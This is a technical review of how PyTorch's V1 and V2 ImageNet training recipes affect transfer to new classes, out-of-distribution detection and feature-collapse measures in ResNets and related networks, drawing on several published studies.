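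Wide ResNet-50 is the clear exception. Its V2 weights do better on eight of the nine datasets, with gains of 5.2 points on both food and cars. The reason seems to be its V1 weights, which have the lowest accuracy of the 11 older networks on flowers, food, iNaturalist, cars and aircraft. On aircraft they reach 27.64%, while the other ten range from 35.47% to 44.32%. Its V2 weights score 28.03% on aircraft, which is ordinary for V2. The old training recipe alone doesn't explain the weak V1 result, because PyTorch's developers used much the same recipe for ResNet-152, whose V1 features did better. The wider layers or an unlucky training run could be responsible.

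The MobileNetV3 pair is the most informative about causes, because its two recipes differ mainly in the altered training targets. V2 still lost 6.7 points on aircraft, 3.9 on flowers and 3.3 on cars, and gained 1.9 on pets. Label smoothing alone had a similar effect, so the altered targets are a plausible cause, though not the only possible one. V2 lost more in most other pairs, so other parts of the recipe may contribute to those losses.

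Two rows have labels that don't match their ImageNet accuracies. The row for RegNetY-8GF gives the accuracies that PyTorch lists for RegNetX-8GF, and the poster's row for the larger ResNeXt gives those of the smaller one. This makes it unclear which architectures these results belong to, but doesn't affect the comparison of V1 with V2, provided both versions in a row come from the same network.

### ImageNet accuracy still works within a recipe

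The eight RegNets nearly show Simpson's paradox when grouped by the two recipes. The figures below are calculated from their published results, with probe accuracy averaged over the nine datasets.

| Weights | Average ImageNet accuracy | Average probe accuracy | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 78.2% | 64.8% | 0.93 |
| V2 | 80.7% | 60.4% | 0.93 |
| V1 and V2 together | 79.5% | 62.6% | 0.26 |

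ImageNet accuracy is a good guide for choosing among RegNets with V1 weights, or among those with V2 weights. But switching the same architecture from V1 to V2 raises ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points and lowers average probe accuracy by 4.5. As a result, the relation between ImageNet and probe accuracy is nearly hidden when models from both recipes are pooled.

Kornblith and colleagues had found the same thing with 16 other architectures, where differences in recipe hid a nearly perfect trend. The RegNets make the cause easier to see because each architecture appears once with each recipe. They are also similar to one another, so the two correlations of 0.93 mainly reflect the effect of making one kind of network larger.

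### One setting for every probe

A linear probe's accuracy depends both on the features it is supposed to measure and on how well the new layer was trained. Chou and colleagues trained every probe for 50 passes with the Adam optimiser, at an initial learning rate of 0.1, and averaged three runs with different random seeds. Averaging reduces the noise from training the probe, but it can't correct a training setting that suits one version's features better than the other's.

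Feature scale is one way this could happen. Adam divides each correction by the recent size of the gradients, so early in training a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the features are. Suppose a network has 2,048 features with an average value of 0.5. If all the weights for one class move up by 0.1, the logit for that class rises by about 102. In a second network with an average of 0.05, it would rise by about 10. Even a gap of 10 between two logits makes softmax give the larger one almost all the probability. Steps that are large for the second network are therefore far too large for the first.

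V1 and V2 differ in weight decay and training targets, both of which can change the scale of the features. The paper doesn't show which version the setting favours. Kornblith and colleagues took more care in their study of 16 networks, tuning the probe to each network's features. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that chooses its own step sizes, and tried 45 regularisation strengths for each dataset, from 0.000001 to 100,000, using a validation set to choose between them.

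The shared setting seems to have kept accuracy well below what was possible. On cars, ResNet-152's V1 weights reached 48.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 60.3% in the earlier experiment with nine losses. The two networks were trained differently, so the probe may not explain the whole difference. On pets, the two studies agree to within a percentage point.

The poster by Chou and colleagues raises the same doubt. One of its diagrams shows a pair that can be identified as RegNetX-1.6GF from its ImageNet accuracies, 77.04% and 79.67%. The diagram gives probe accuracies on cars of 77.38% for V1 and 70.83% for V2, but the poster's table gives 53.96% and 40.46%. The poster doesn't explain the discrepancy, though an obvious possible explanation is that the probes were trained differently. V1 leads by 6.6 points in the diagram and 13.5 in the table, so the direction of the result on cars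 looks more reliable than its size.

The way the pictures were prepared is a smaller worry. Chou and colleagues resized each new picture to 224 by 224 pixels for every network, without cropping. For ResNet-50, the recommended preparation of a square picture makes objects about 14% larger than this for V1 and 4% larger for V2. The shared method is closer to the preparation recommended for V2, so it probably didn't cause V1's lead.

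### After fine-tuning

Chou and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks from V1 and V2 weights on flowers and cars, two of the datasets where V2 had done worse under a probe. They trained both versions with the same settings for 50 passes over the data and measured accuracy at 40 points, most of them early. Both versions reached similar accuracy by the end, though V1 sometimes learned faster at the start.

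This agrees with the experiment on nine losses, where large differences between frozen features mostly vanished after fine-tuning. If V2's features have lost information about makes of car, 8,144 labelled car pictures are apparently enough to restore it. V1's faster start could matter to someone who can make only a few passes over the new data. But V1 started faster only sometimes, which is a weak basis for choosing it, and the two versions might have differed less with a learning rate tuned for each.

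The flower experiment may also have been unusually easy. The paper lists 6,149 training pictures, but Kornblith and colleagues trained on only 2,040. The two numbers add up to 8,189, the size of the whole dataset, so the paper seems to have swapped the usual training and test sets. With three times as many pictures to learn from, the starting weights should matter less, so the similar final results on flowers don't show what would happen with a small training set. The result on cars doesn't have this problem.

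### Scenes and object detection

V2 did better than V1 in a small outside test of ResNet-50. DebuggerCafe's *A Detailed Comparison Between PyTorch IMAGENET1K_V1 and IMAGENET1K_V2 Weights* used 14,034 training and 3,000 validation photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests, glaciers and streets. With the rest of the network frozen, a new last layer reached 89.27% validation accuracy on V1's features and 90.87% on V2's, a difference of 48 photographs.

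This doesn't contradict the larger study, in which V2 also did better on scenes for all the larger networks. Six broad categories hardly test the fine distinctions on which V2 lost most. The winner also depended on how long the probe was trained. V1 led by 87.93% to 87.30% after one pass over the data, and V2 overtook it later.

With the whole network trained, V2 finished at 93.83% and V1 at 91.67%. But the training logs show a learning rate of 0.0005 for V1 and 0.0001 for V2, although the printed commands are the same, so the 2.2-point difference can't be credited to V2's weights. DebuggerCafe notes that V1's accuracy fluctuated and that a lower rate would probably have been better. An earlier post on the same site found that V2 also beat V1 for EfficientNet-B1 after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. That dataset's broad classes, such as cats and trucks, overlap heavily with ImageNet's.

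Object detection is a harder kind of transfer because the network has to locate each object as well as name it. Developers usually start from an ImageNet classifier, add new layers and train most of the combined network on detection data. The usual metric is mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that measures how well the network finds objects and how accurately it draws boxes around them.

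In the GitHub discussion *Improve the accuracy of Detection & Segmentation models* (datumbox, 2022), a contributor used torchvision's new ResNet-50 weights in a detector called RetinaNet and obtained 41.9 mAP, compared with 38.3 before. The contributor also mentions several improvements to the detector's training, and it isn't clear whether the earlier figure included them. Another participant gained 3.4 points with the Faster R-CNN detector by switching to ResNet weights from the timm library, which also come from a modern training recipe, but not torchvision's.

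Gains of this size are plausible because the detectors were fine-tuned, which removes most of V2's disadvantage, and because the objects they detect are mostly everyday ones that ImageNet also covers. But neither result is a controlled comparison of V1 and V2.

Torchvision's own detectors don't supply one either. In PyTorch's *Object detection reference training scripts*, the commands for Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN all start from V1 weights for ResNet-50. The scripts record how the developers trained particular models, so they may have used V1 only because V2 weights didn't exist yet. Torchvision also has a detector named FasterRCNN_ResNet50_FPN_V2, which scores 46.7 mAP against 37.0 for the original, but that "V2" refers to a new design of the detector. According to PyTorch, the new design does about twice as much computation per picture, so the 9.7-point gain doesn't measure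 the effect of the newer ImageNet weights.

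## V1 against V2 at recognising unknown classes

Under a linear probe, V1's features usually beat V2's on new classes. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the network only has to detect that a picture shows none of its 1,000 classes. Early studies suggested that more accurate classifiers are also better at this. Torchvision's ResNet-50 weights are a clear counterexample under one common detection score, where the more accurate V2 does worse than V1, but the two are almost equal under some other scores.

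### The case for accurate classifiers

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained small networks on some of the classes in standard datasets and held back the others as unknown. Networks that classified the known classes more accurately also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones, with a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC. The team also tested public ImageNet networks on classes from the larger ImageNet collection. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes close to the known ones in ImageNet's tree of categories and 0.63 for distant ones. Within the ResNet family it was at least 0.99.

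They explain the link by calibration. When a calibrated network gives its answer a probability of 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. If more accurate networks are also better calibrated, a low probability from them is a more reliable sign that the picture shows an unknown class.

Vaze and colleagues then tried to improve detection by building better classifiers through longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, AUROC rose from a previously published 57.7% to 82.7%. It reached 83.0% when they used the largest logit as the score instead of the largest softmax probability.

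Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, compared 525 public classifiers, using the largest softmax probability as the score. They removed unknown classes that overlap with known ones. For example, they removed "bear" because ImageNet contains brown bears. They also built a separate test for each network, sorting the unknown classes by how confident that network was on them. A fixed test can have the same bias as ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-O, which its makers also filtered with a ResNet-50, all the other networks beat ResNet-50.

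The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. It fell to between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the networks, no doubt partly because their accuracies differ less. The networks in both studies predate torchvision's V2 weights, and most comparisons were between networks that differed in both architecture and training recipe.

### One pair of networks under eight scores

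Xiong and colleagues noticed that nearly all the leading detection methods were tested on V1 weights, although V2 had been available for years. They compared the two versions on OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark that takes images of known classes from ImageNet and images of unknown classes from five other datasets. Two of the five are "near" sets, whose classes resemble ImageNet's, and three are "far" sets. The AUROCs below weight the near and far groups equally.

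The simplest of their scores is the largest logit:

S(x) = max over classes j of v[j]

Training raises the logit of the true class, so a picture from a known class should have at least one high logit. The largest logit tends to be lower for a picture from an unknown class, since the model has no output for that class.

The nearest-neighbour score uses the penultimate features f instead:

S(x) = −‖f − f_k‖

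Here f_k is the feature vector of the k-th closest training picture. If a picture belongs to a known class, its feature vector should be close to those of that class's training pictures, so the distance should be small and the score high. The score does not use the last layer.

| Score | Computed from | V1 | V2 | V2 with a retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | features | 80.64% | 79.91% | 79.91% |
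| GEN | softmax probabilities | 83.31% | 82.46% | 83.10% |
| Largest softmax probability | softmax probabilities | 80.63% | 77.01% | 81.61% |
| Largest logit | logits | 83.02% | 72.84% | 83.08% |
| Energy, a smooth version of the largest logit | logits | 82.68% | 52.88% | 81.83% |
| ASH | logits, after reshaping the features | 83.97% | 53.53% | 81.70% |
| ViM | features and logits | 82.38% | 57.01% | 83.10% |
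| NNGuide | features and logits | 86.68% | 65.77% | 77.54% |

V2 is more accurate than V1 in this experiment (80.92% against 76.18%), but its AUROC is 10.2 points lower with the largest logit as the score. A threshold on that score that accepts 95% of known pictures also accepts 53% of unknown ones with V1 and 85% with V2. With the energy score, V2 is barely better than guessing. The drop in AUROC from V1 to V2 is only 0.7 points with the nearest-neighbour score and 0.9 with GEN.

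The two scores that use only softmax probabilities lose far less than the five that use logits. Adding the same amount to all of a picture's logits leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged but changes the largest logit and the energy score. V2's probabilities therefore still contain much of the information that its raw logits obscure. Someone who wants V2's higher accuracy can use GEN to keep most of V1's detection ability without retraining. But V1 with NNGuide is still 4.2 points ahead of V2 with its best score in the table.

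Xiong and colleagues tested four more pairs using the largest logit. In their supplement, V2 scored lower than V1 by 3.0 points for MobileNetV2, 8.1 for a RegNet, 8.3 for ResNeXt-50 and 16.4 for Wide ResNet-50. For MobileNetV2, V2 was 1.9 points better on the near sets but 7.9 worse on the far ones. The supplement also labels a ConvNeXt and two transformers "v2", but these have no counterpart trained with the older recipe, so they can't show the effect of changing the recipe.

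### Label smoothing and CutMix do most of the damage

To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on 200 of ImageNet's classes. They started from the old recipe, added one ingredient at a time, and averaged three runs of each version.

| Training recipe | Accuracy | AUROC, largest logit | AUROC, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 86.37% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| with twice as many passes | 87.01% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
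| with new weight decay settings | 86.37% | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| with weight averaging (EMA) | 86.40% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| with random erasing | 86.54% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| with TrivialAugment | 87.04% | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| with mixup | 87.11% | 86.5% | 86.1% |
| with CutMix | 86.30% | 82.5% | 85.2% |
| with mixup and CutMix together | 86.86% | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| with label smoothing | 86.87% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
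| Full V2 recipe | 88.08% | 82.0% | 86.6% |

Xiong and colleagues blame label smoothing and mixup, but they use "mixup" for the combination of mixup and CutMix. At torchvision's settings, mixup alone lowers AUROC under the largest-logit score by only 0.5 points, while CutMix lowers it by 4.6 and label smoothing by 3.0. Random erasing, TrivialAugment, longer training, weight decay and EMA each change it by less than a point. Under the nearest-neighbour score, no single ingredient lowers AUROC by more than about 1.4 points, and the full V2 recipe does as well as the V1 recipe.

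Stronger mixup also lowers AUROC, from 86.5% at α = 0.2 to 81.8% at α = 10. Whether label smoothing is used matters more than how strong it is, since AUROC is 84.0% at a strength of 0.1 and 84.7% at 0.5.

The full recipe lowers the score by 5 points in this small experiment and by 10 on the full ImageNet, so the likely causes found here don't explain the whole loss. The effect also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment alone raised the largest-logit AUROC from 89.3% to 93.7%, while the full V2 recipe left it almost unchanged at 89.1%.

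This helps explain why Vaze and colleagues got excellent results when they combined label smoothing with the largest logit, even though the two appear to be a poor match. They changed several things at once on small datasets, and the total gain on TinyImageNet was about 25 points, so they could easily have missed a loss of 3 points from label smoothing.

### How the largest logit loses its meaning

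Each training step moves the true class's logit according to the difference between its target and its current probability, raising the logit if the probability is below the target and lowering it if the probability is above. Suppose the network gives a picture's true class a probability of 0.95. The ordinary target is 1, so training raises the logit. With label smoothing at 0.1, the target is 0.9001, so training lowers it.

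Training on blended pictures has a similar effect. If a picture is 70% whippet, training lowers the whippet logit whenever the predicted probability of whippet exceeds 0.7. CutMix does more damage than mixup in torchvision's recipe, partly because of their settings. The recipe uses α = 1 for CutMix, so the larger share of a picture averages 75%, while mixup uses α = 0.2, so most blends are faint and have a top target close to 1. But CutMix also did worse when both used α = 1, with an AUROC of 82.5% against 84.7% for mixup.

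Lower logits harm detection when those of known pictures shrink by a larger proportion than those of unknown ones. If the largest logit falls from 10 to 6 (40%) on a known picture and from 8 to 6.4 (20%) on an unknown one, the known picture ends up with the lower score. If every picture's largest logit fell by 3, or by 30%, the ranking would stay the same and detection would not suffer.

More generally, let r be the proportional fall for known pictures and q the fall for unknown ones. A known picture with largest logit s stays ahead of an unknown one with a positive largest logit u only if

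s / u > (1 − q) / (1 − r)

With falls of 40% for known pictures and 20% for unknown ones, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. A known picture's starting logit must therefore be at least a third higher than the unknown picture's to stay above it. Every pair with a starting ratio between 1 and 1.33 changes order, and AUROC falls by the share of such pairs.

Xiong and colleagues prove a version of this result, but the proof assumes that the largest logit shrinks more on known pictures than on unknown ones. Their measurements on the 200-class networks support the assumption. Label smoothing and the mixup–CutMix combination shrank the largest logits proportionally more on known pictures, while random erasing and TrivialAugment barely changed them. This is plausible because training acts directly on the logits of known classes and affects unknown pictures only through shared parameters.

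### Retraining only the last layer

If much of the damage is in the logits, a new last layer might repair it. Xiong and colleagues trained one on V2's frozen features with ordinary targets, in effect a linear probe on ImageNet's classes. This raised ResNet-50's largest-logit AUROC from 72.84% to 83.08%, slightly above V1, while accuracy fell only from 80.92% to 80.31%. Using 10% of the training images gave a large improvement, and using 20% to 30% gave the full benefit.

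Although the repaired network matches V1's AUROC, it accepts more unknown pictures when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. It accepts 63% of unknown pictures, down from 85% before the repair, while V1 accepts 53%. With NNGuide, the repaired network is still 9.1 points below V1. The nearest-neighbour score can't change, because the repair leaves the features the same.

The repair works less well on some other networks. Wide ResNet-50 recovers to an AUROC of 80.3%, compared with 83.9% for V1. MobileNetV2 gains 2.2 points of AUROC but loses 2 points of accuracy, which leaves it less accurate than its V1 version. In the 200-class experiment, the network trained with label smoothing recovers only from 84.0% to 84.9%, less than a third of what it had lost. So label smoothing must also have changed the features in a way that affects this score.

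Training the whole network for a little longer can help more. Xiong and colleagues designed a recipe that drops label smoothing and trains on both ordinary and blended pictures. An extra term in the loss pushes the largest logits of the ordinary pictures above those of the blends. After ten more passes with this recipe, V2 had an AUROC of 84.6% and an accuracy of 79.86%, both higher than V1's. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch with it for 100 passes had almost the same AUROC, 84.8%, but an accuracy of only 77.70%.

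### Fifty-six ResNet-50s and 21 detectors

One pair of checkpoints can't show whether accuracy and detection usually conflict. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet alone and adapted from Gavrikov and Keuper's collection. They combined each network with 21 detectors, or ways of computing a score, and retuned the detectors' settings. Their eight test sets include the five that Xiong and colleagues used, plus handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images.

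The baseline, probably V1, has an average AUROC of 89.07% over all detectors and test sets. V2 is the most accurate of the 56 networks but has the second-lowest average AUROC, 74.33%. The lowest is from a network trained against strong adversarial attacks, whose accuracy is 54.55%.

Across all the networks, accuracy and AUROC are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.04. Up to the baseline's accuracy, AUROC rises with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38. Above it, AUROC falls slightly as accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.082, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. This small correlation is statistically significant only because Krumpl and colleagues pooled thousands of individual results.

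Pooling also hides some of the pattern, because results differ so much between detectors and between test sets. Averaging each network's results first, using the figures in the supplement, gives a rank correlation of −0.58 between accuracy and detection performance among the 27 networks at or above the baseline's accuracy. The more accurate networks in this collection therefore tend to be worse at detection, but accuracy is almost no help in predicting how a particular detector will do on a particular test set.

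Higher accuracy doesn't seem to be what causes the decline. Networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in AUROC:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 89.54% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| timm's A3 recipe | 77.45% | 79.07% |
| timm's A2 recipe | 79.86% | 86.74% |
| timm's A1 recipe | 80.14% | 84.65% |
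| timm's A1h recipe | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| Torchvision V2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

AutoAugment and AugMix slightly improve on the baseline in both columns. Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and AUROC among the augmentation methods or among the improved recipes. The decline above the baseline therefore mostly reflects which recipes happen to produce the most accurate networks.

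### Why detection improves with accuracy at first

Adversarially trained networks dominate the range below the baseline, so the rise there partly reflects one family of training methods. Some of it is also simple arithmetic. AUROC is an average over known pictures, including those that the network classifies wrongly:

AUROC = accuracy × AUROC for correct pictures + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC for wrong ones

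With the largest softmax probability as the score, AUROC averages 90.7% for correctly classified pictures and 67.7% for misclassified ones. The second figure is lower because misclassified pictures, like those of unknown classes, often have a low probability. If these averages stay fixed, raising accuracy from 54.55% to the baseline's 76.19% adds 5.0 points of AUROC. Going from the baseline to V2 adds only 1.1 more, which a harmful training recipe can easily outweigh. For GRAM, a detector that compares statistics from many layers, the AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified pictures are almost identical, so higher accuracy adds nothing in this way.

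The argument from calibration also fails for V2. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and its accuracy is 41.3 points, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. V2 is wrong on only 19% of the pictures, so overconfidence can account for at most 19 of those 41 points, which means its probabilities are mostly too low. V2 is more accurate than the baseline but much worse calibrated, which Vaze and colleagues' explanation doesn't allow for. Calibration isn't a reliable guide to AUROC either, since calibration error has a rank correlation of only −0.17 with it across all the results.

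### The network and the detector have to match

Krumpl and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in AUROC comes from each source. The category of unknown pictures accounts for 34.22%, the network alone for 9.69% and the detector alone for 7.08%. The interaction between network and detector accounts for 21.05%, more than the network and detector effects combined. This interaction means that the margin between detectors varies from network to network, and the best choice of detector changes with the training recipe.

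ReAct is an extreme example. It clips unusually large feature values before computing the logits, because ordinary networks tend to produce irregular peaks on unknown pictures. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures, it lets through 17% of the unknown plants in one test set on the baseline and 89% on V2. V2's feature vectors are on average only about a third as long as the baseline's, and far more of their values are close to zero, so they lack the peaks that ReAct relies on. Using the largest logit as the score lets through 31% of the unknown plants on the baseline, 58% on a mixup network, 71% on a CutMix network and 78% on V2. This supports Xiong and colleagues' account of the mechanism on a full-size network.

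GRAM's AUROC, by contrast, is on average only 1.7 points lower across the networks than on the baseline. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors of this kind, which rely on distances or feature statistics, for networks trained with modern recipes. They also suspect that researchers tuned many detectors to the ordinary ResNet-50 they usually test on. Part of V1's lead may therefore come from the use of detectors developed for networks like it.

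### Poor detection doesn't imply poor transfer

These results add little to the evidence that V2's features transfer badly, because the largest logit depends on the last layer, which a linear probe for a new task replaces. When Xiong and colleagues replaced only that layer, ResNet-50's V2 weights no longer did worse than V1 under this score.

Even a score based on features measures something different from transfer. Suppose a network maps all 102 kinds of flower to one point, far from every ImageNet training picture. The nearest-neighbour score would flag every flower as unknown, but no probe could distinguish a rose from a tulip. If another network separated the kinds of flower but placed them among the ImageNet pictures, a probe would do well and detection would fail. V2 nearly ties with V1 under the nearest-neighbour score and has a low largest-logit AUROC, but neither result shows whether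 its features transfer as well as V1's.

A network can get worse at detecting unknown classes even when its features transfer better. Of the five pairs that Xiong and colleagues tested, Wide ResNet-50 had the largest loss in detection with V2, 16.4 points. Yet its V2 features did better than its V1 features on eight of the nine transfer datasets, although an unusually weak V1 network probably contributed to that result. Retraining the last layer only partly restores detection, which shows that label smoothing changes the features as well as the logits. It doesn't show whether that change removes information about new classes, which the linear probes test much more directly.

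## Measurements inside the network that may explain weaker transfer

Linear probes show that V2's features usually work worse than V1's on new classes, but they don't show what changed in the features. One hypothesis is that newer training recipes pull the features of each ImageNet class into a tighter cluster, which removes differences within the class that another task may need.

Class separation, which tracked probe accuracy closely across nine losses, is one measure of this tightening, and researchers have proposed several others. Such measures would help in choosing a checkpoint because they require only ImageNet images, not data from the new task.

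### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described the extreme case, which they named neural collapse. They trained three families of networks on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and continued training after the networks classified almost every training picture correctly. The features of each class moved closer to the class average. The class averages moved towards equal distances from the overall average, with equal angles between them. For C classes, the cosine of that angle approaches −1/(C − 1). The angle is 120° for three classes, which gives the regular triangle that label smoothing produced in the earlier plots, and almost 90° for 1,000 classes. Accuracy on test pictures of the same classes improved as neural collapse developed.

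The usual score for the shrinking clusters is NC1. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, define it as

NC1 = (1/C) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class averages, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. The † marks a pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse. With a single feature and two classes centred at −1 and +1, Σ_B is 1. If the standard deviation within each class is 0.5, NC1 is 0.25/2, or 0.125. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, NC1 falls to 0.005.

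NC1 leaves out much of what a new task might use. Suppose a second feature records the colour of the background, and its average is the same for both classes. The pseudo-inverse gives that feature a weight of zero, so NC1 is the same whether the background varies widely or not at all. The averages of 1,000 classes differ in at most 999 independent directions, so more than half of the 2,048 directions in ResNet-50's feature space don't affect NC1.

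Measurements of neural collapse also depend on whether they use training or test pictures. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a ResNet-18's features collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training pictures but not on the test pictures. Larger training sets gave weaker collapse on training pictures but tighter clusters on test pictures. In their transfer experiments, more collapse on the training pictures was associated with worse features for the new task.

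### The tunnel effect, rank and dimension

Collapse can begin well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained VGG-19, a plain 19-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear probe to each layer. By the seventh layer, the probe had reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy but compressed the features heavily.

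They measured the compression by numerical rank, the number of directions whose variance is more than a thousandth of the largest variance. In the tunnel, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. They then fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs. Accuracy on these new classes was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank.

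Training on more classes shortens the tunnel. In a ResNet-34, the tunnel began at layer 20 for CIFAR-10 but at layer 29 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. This fits the earlier finding that most public networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes had no tunnel, and that the V2 ResNet-50 had only a weak one. A long tunnel therefore probably doesn't explain V2's losses on new classes, though milder compression near the end of the network might.

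Numerical rank counts a direction fully or not at all. The participation ratio takes account of how evenly the variance is spread:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The λs are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. For the eigenvalues 4, 4, 4 and 4, the ratio is 16²/64, or 4. For 13, 1, 1 and 1, it is 16²/172, or about 1.5. Both lists have a total variance of 16 and a numerical rank of 4, but in the second, 13/16 of the variance lies along one direction.

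### Reducing collapse on purpose

Harun and colleagues first compared layers within a network. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with a projector between the feature extractor and the last layer, and froze the projector's weights in an arrangement that encourages collapse. They then fitted probes for eight other datasets. In VGG17, a relative of VGG-19, NC1 fell from 2.18 before the projector to 0.39 after it, and average probe accuracy fell from 58.2% to 33.6%. A ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer showed the same pattern. This is weak evidence about collapse itself, because Harun and colleagues designed the projector to impede transfer and the two layers also differ in other ways.

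Their better test changes the loss. It adds a penalty that pushes pictures apart:

penalty = −α × average of log(distance to the nearest other picture in the batch)

They first rescale each feature vector to length 1, so the network can't lower the penalty by making all its features larger. In a small experiment with ten ImageNet classes and no projector, they varied only the penalty's strength, α. Average accuracy on the eight new datasets rose from 22.2% without the penalty to 31.1% at α = 0.1 and 35.0% at α = 1. Accuracy on the ten training classes fell from 90.8% to 87.2%. The hypothesis predicts this trade-off.

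With 100 training classes, the gain was much smaller. At α = 0.05, average accuracy on the new datasets rose from 55.4% to 58.2%. More than half of the increase came from the flowers dataset, where accuracy rose 12 points. The other seven gained 1.4 points on average. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the gain there could be even smaller.

NC1 is also a poor way to rank different networks. The table lists VGG17 networks that Harun and colleagues trained on the 100 classes, all measured before the projector. Each network differs from the one in the first row in one respect.

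| Network | NC1 | Average accuracy on new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, α = 0.05 | 2.18 | 58.2% |
| No penalty | 1.31 | 55.4% |
| Penalty doubled, α = 0.1 | 2.86 | 57.4% |
| Trainable projector | 13.95 | 60.6% |
| Batch normalisation instead of group normalisation | 1.40 | 48.0% |
| Last layer frozen in the collapsed arrangement | 3.79 | 42.6% |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 2.27 | 40.4% |

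Group normalisation standardises features within one image, and batch normalisation does so across a batch of images. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.21. Squared error gives almost the same NC1 as cross-entropy, but its accuracy is 17.7 points lower. Collapse may be only one of the factors that matter, and NC1 may miss some of the variation that a probe uses.

Harun and colleagues also conclude that stronger collapse improves OOD detection. That seems to conflict with the results for the V2 ResNet-50, which is barely better than guessing under the energy score. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that mixup, CutMix and the V2 recipe compress ResNet-50's features and make those of known and unknown pictures overlap more. The conflict may arise partly because Harun and colleagues' method improved on a baseline that label smoothing had probably already weakened. They used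 label smoothing throughout, and with the energy score their ordinary networks accepted between 90% and 97% of unknown pictures at a threshold that accepted 95% of known ones, while guessing would accept 95% of both.

### Effective dimension, radius and utility

The studies of collapse and tunnels mostly compare layers within one network. Someone choosing between V1 and V2 needs to compare the same layer in two networks. Chou and colleagues set out to make this kind of comparison, using measures from a theory of how easily a flat boundary can separate two classes.

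Imagine the features of whippets and goldfish as two clouds of points. Project both clouds onto a random subspace with n dimensions and check whether a flat boundary can still separate them. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest n for which this works at least half the time. A low N_crit means that the classes are easy to separate. For P classes, the theory gives

N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

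The three quantities on the right depend mostly on anchor points, the parts of each cloud that matter most for the boundary. Anchor points play much the same role as the support vectors in a support vector machine.

- **Effective dimension** D is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points of a class vary.
- **Effective radius** R is how far they spread compared with the distance of the class centre from the origin.
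- **Effective utility** Ψ lies between 0 and 1. It drops when classes shrink without becoming easier to separate, and it approaches 0 if every class shrinks to a point.

Between torchvision's V1 and V2 weights for MobileNetV3, the dimension D falls from 13.07 to 10.06 and the utility Ψ from 0.956 to 0.924. Chou and colleagues' table doesn't list R, but if it is 1 for both, N_crit with two classes is 13.7 for V1 and 10.9 for V2. The lower D makes ImageNet classes easier to separate, and the lower Ψ cancels only a little of that gain. For new classes, Chou and colleagues expect a higher D and Ψ to help, because they should mean that the network still uses many different features, some of which another task may need.

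### A sweep on CIFAR-10

Before testing the torchvision weights, Chou and colleagues looked for useful measurements in networks they had trained themselves. They trained architectures from five families of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each for 200 passes through the data. With each of two optimisers, they trained 48 networks per architecture, one for each combination of four learning rates, four weight decays and three random seeds. Every network had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then fitted linear probes for CIFAR-100 and for downscaled ImageNet images.

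Networks with nearly the same CIFAR-10 accuracy often performed very differently on the new classes. Higher effective dimension, utility and participation ratio were associated with better transfer across architectures, optimisers and both new datasets. CIFAR-10 accuracy was only weakly and inconsistently related to transfer. NC1 was less reliable than the best measures. Numerical rank did well in most settings but failed in a few, such as VGG-19 with one of the optimisers. The measures worked about as well on training images as on test images.

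The narrow range of CIFAR-10 accuracies puts accuracy at a disadvantage here, though users choosing a network face much the same range. A bigger limitation is that the sweep varied only the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and seed. It didn't include label smoothing, mixup or CutMix, the training techniques that most plausibly explain V2's losses.

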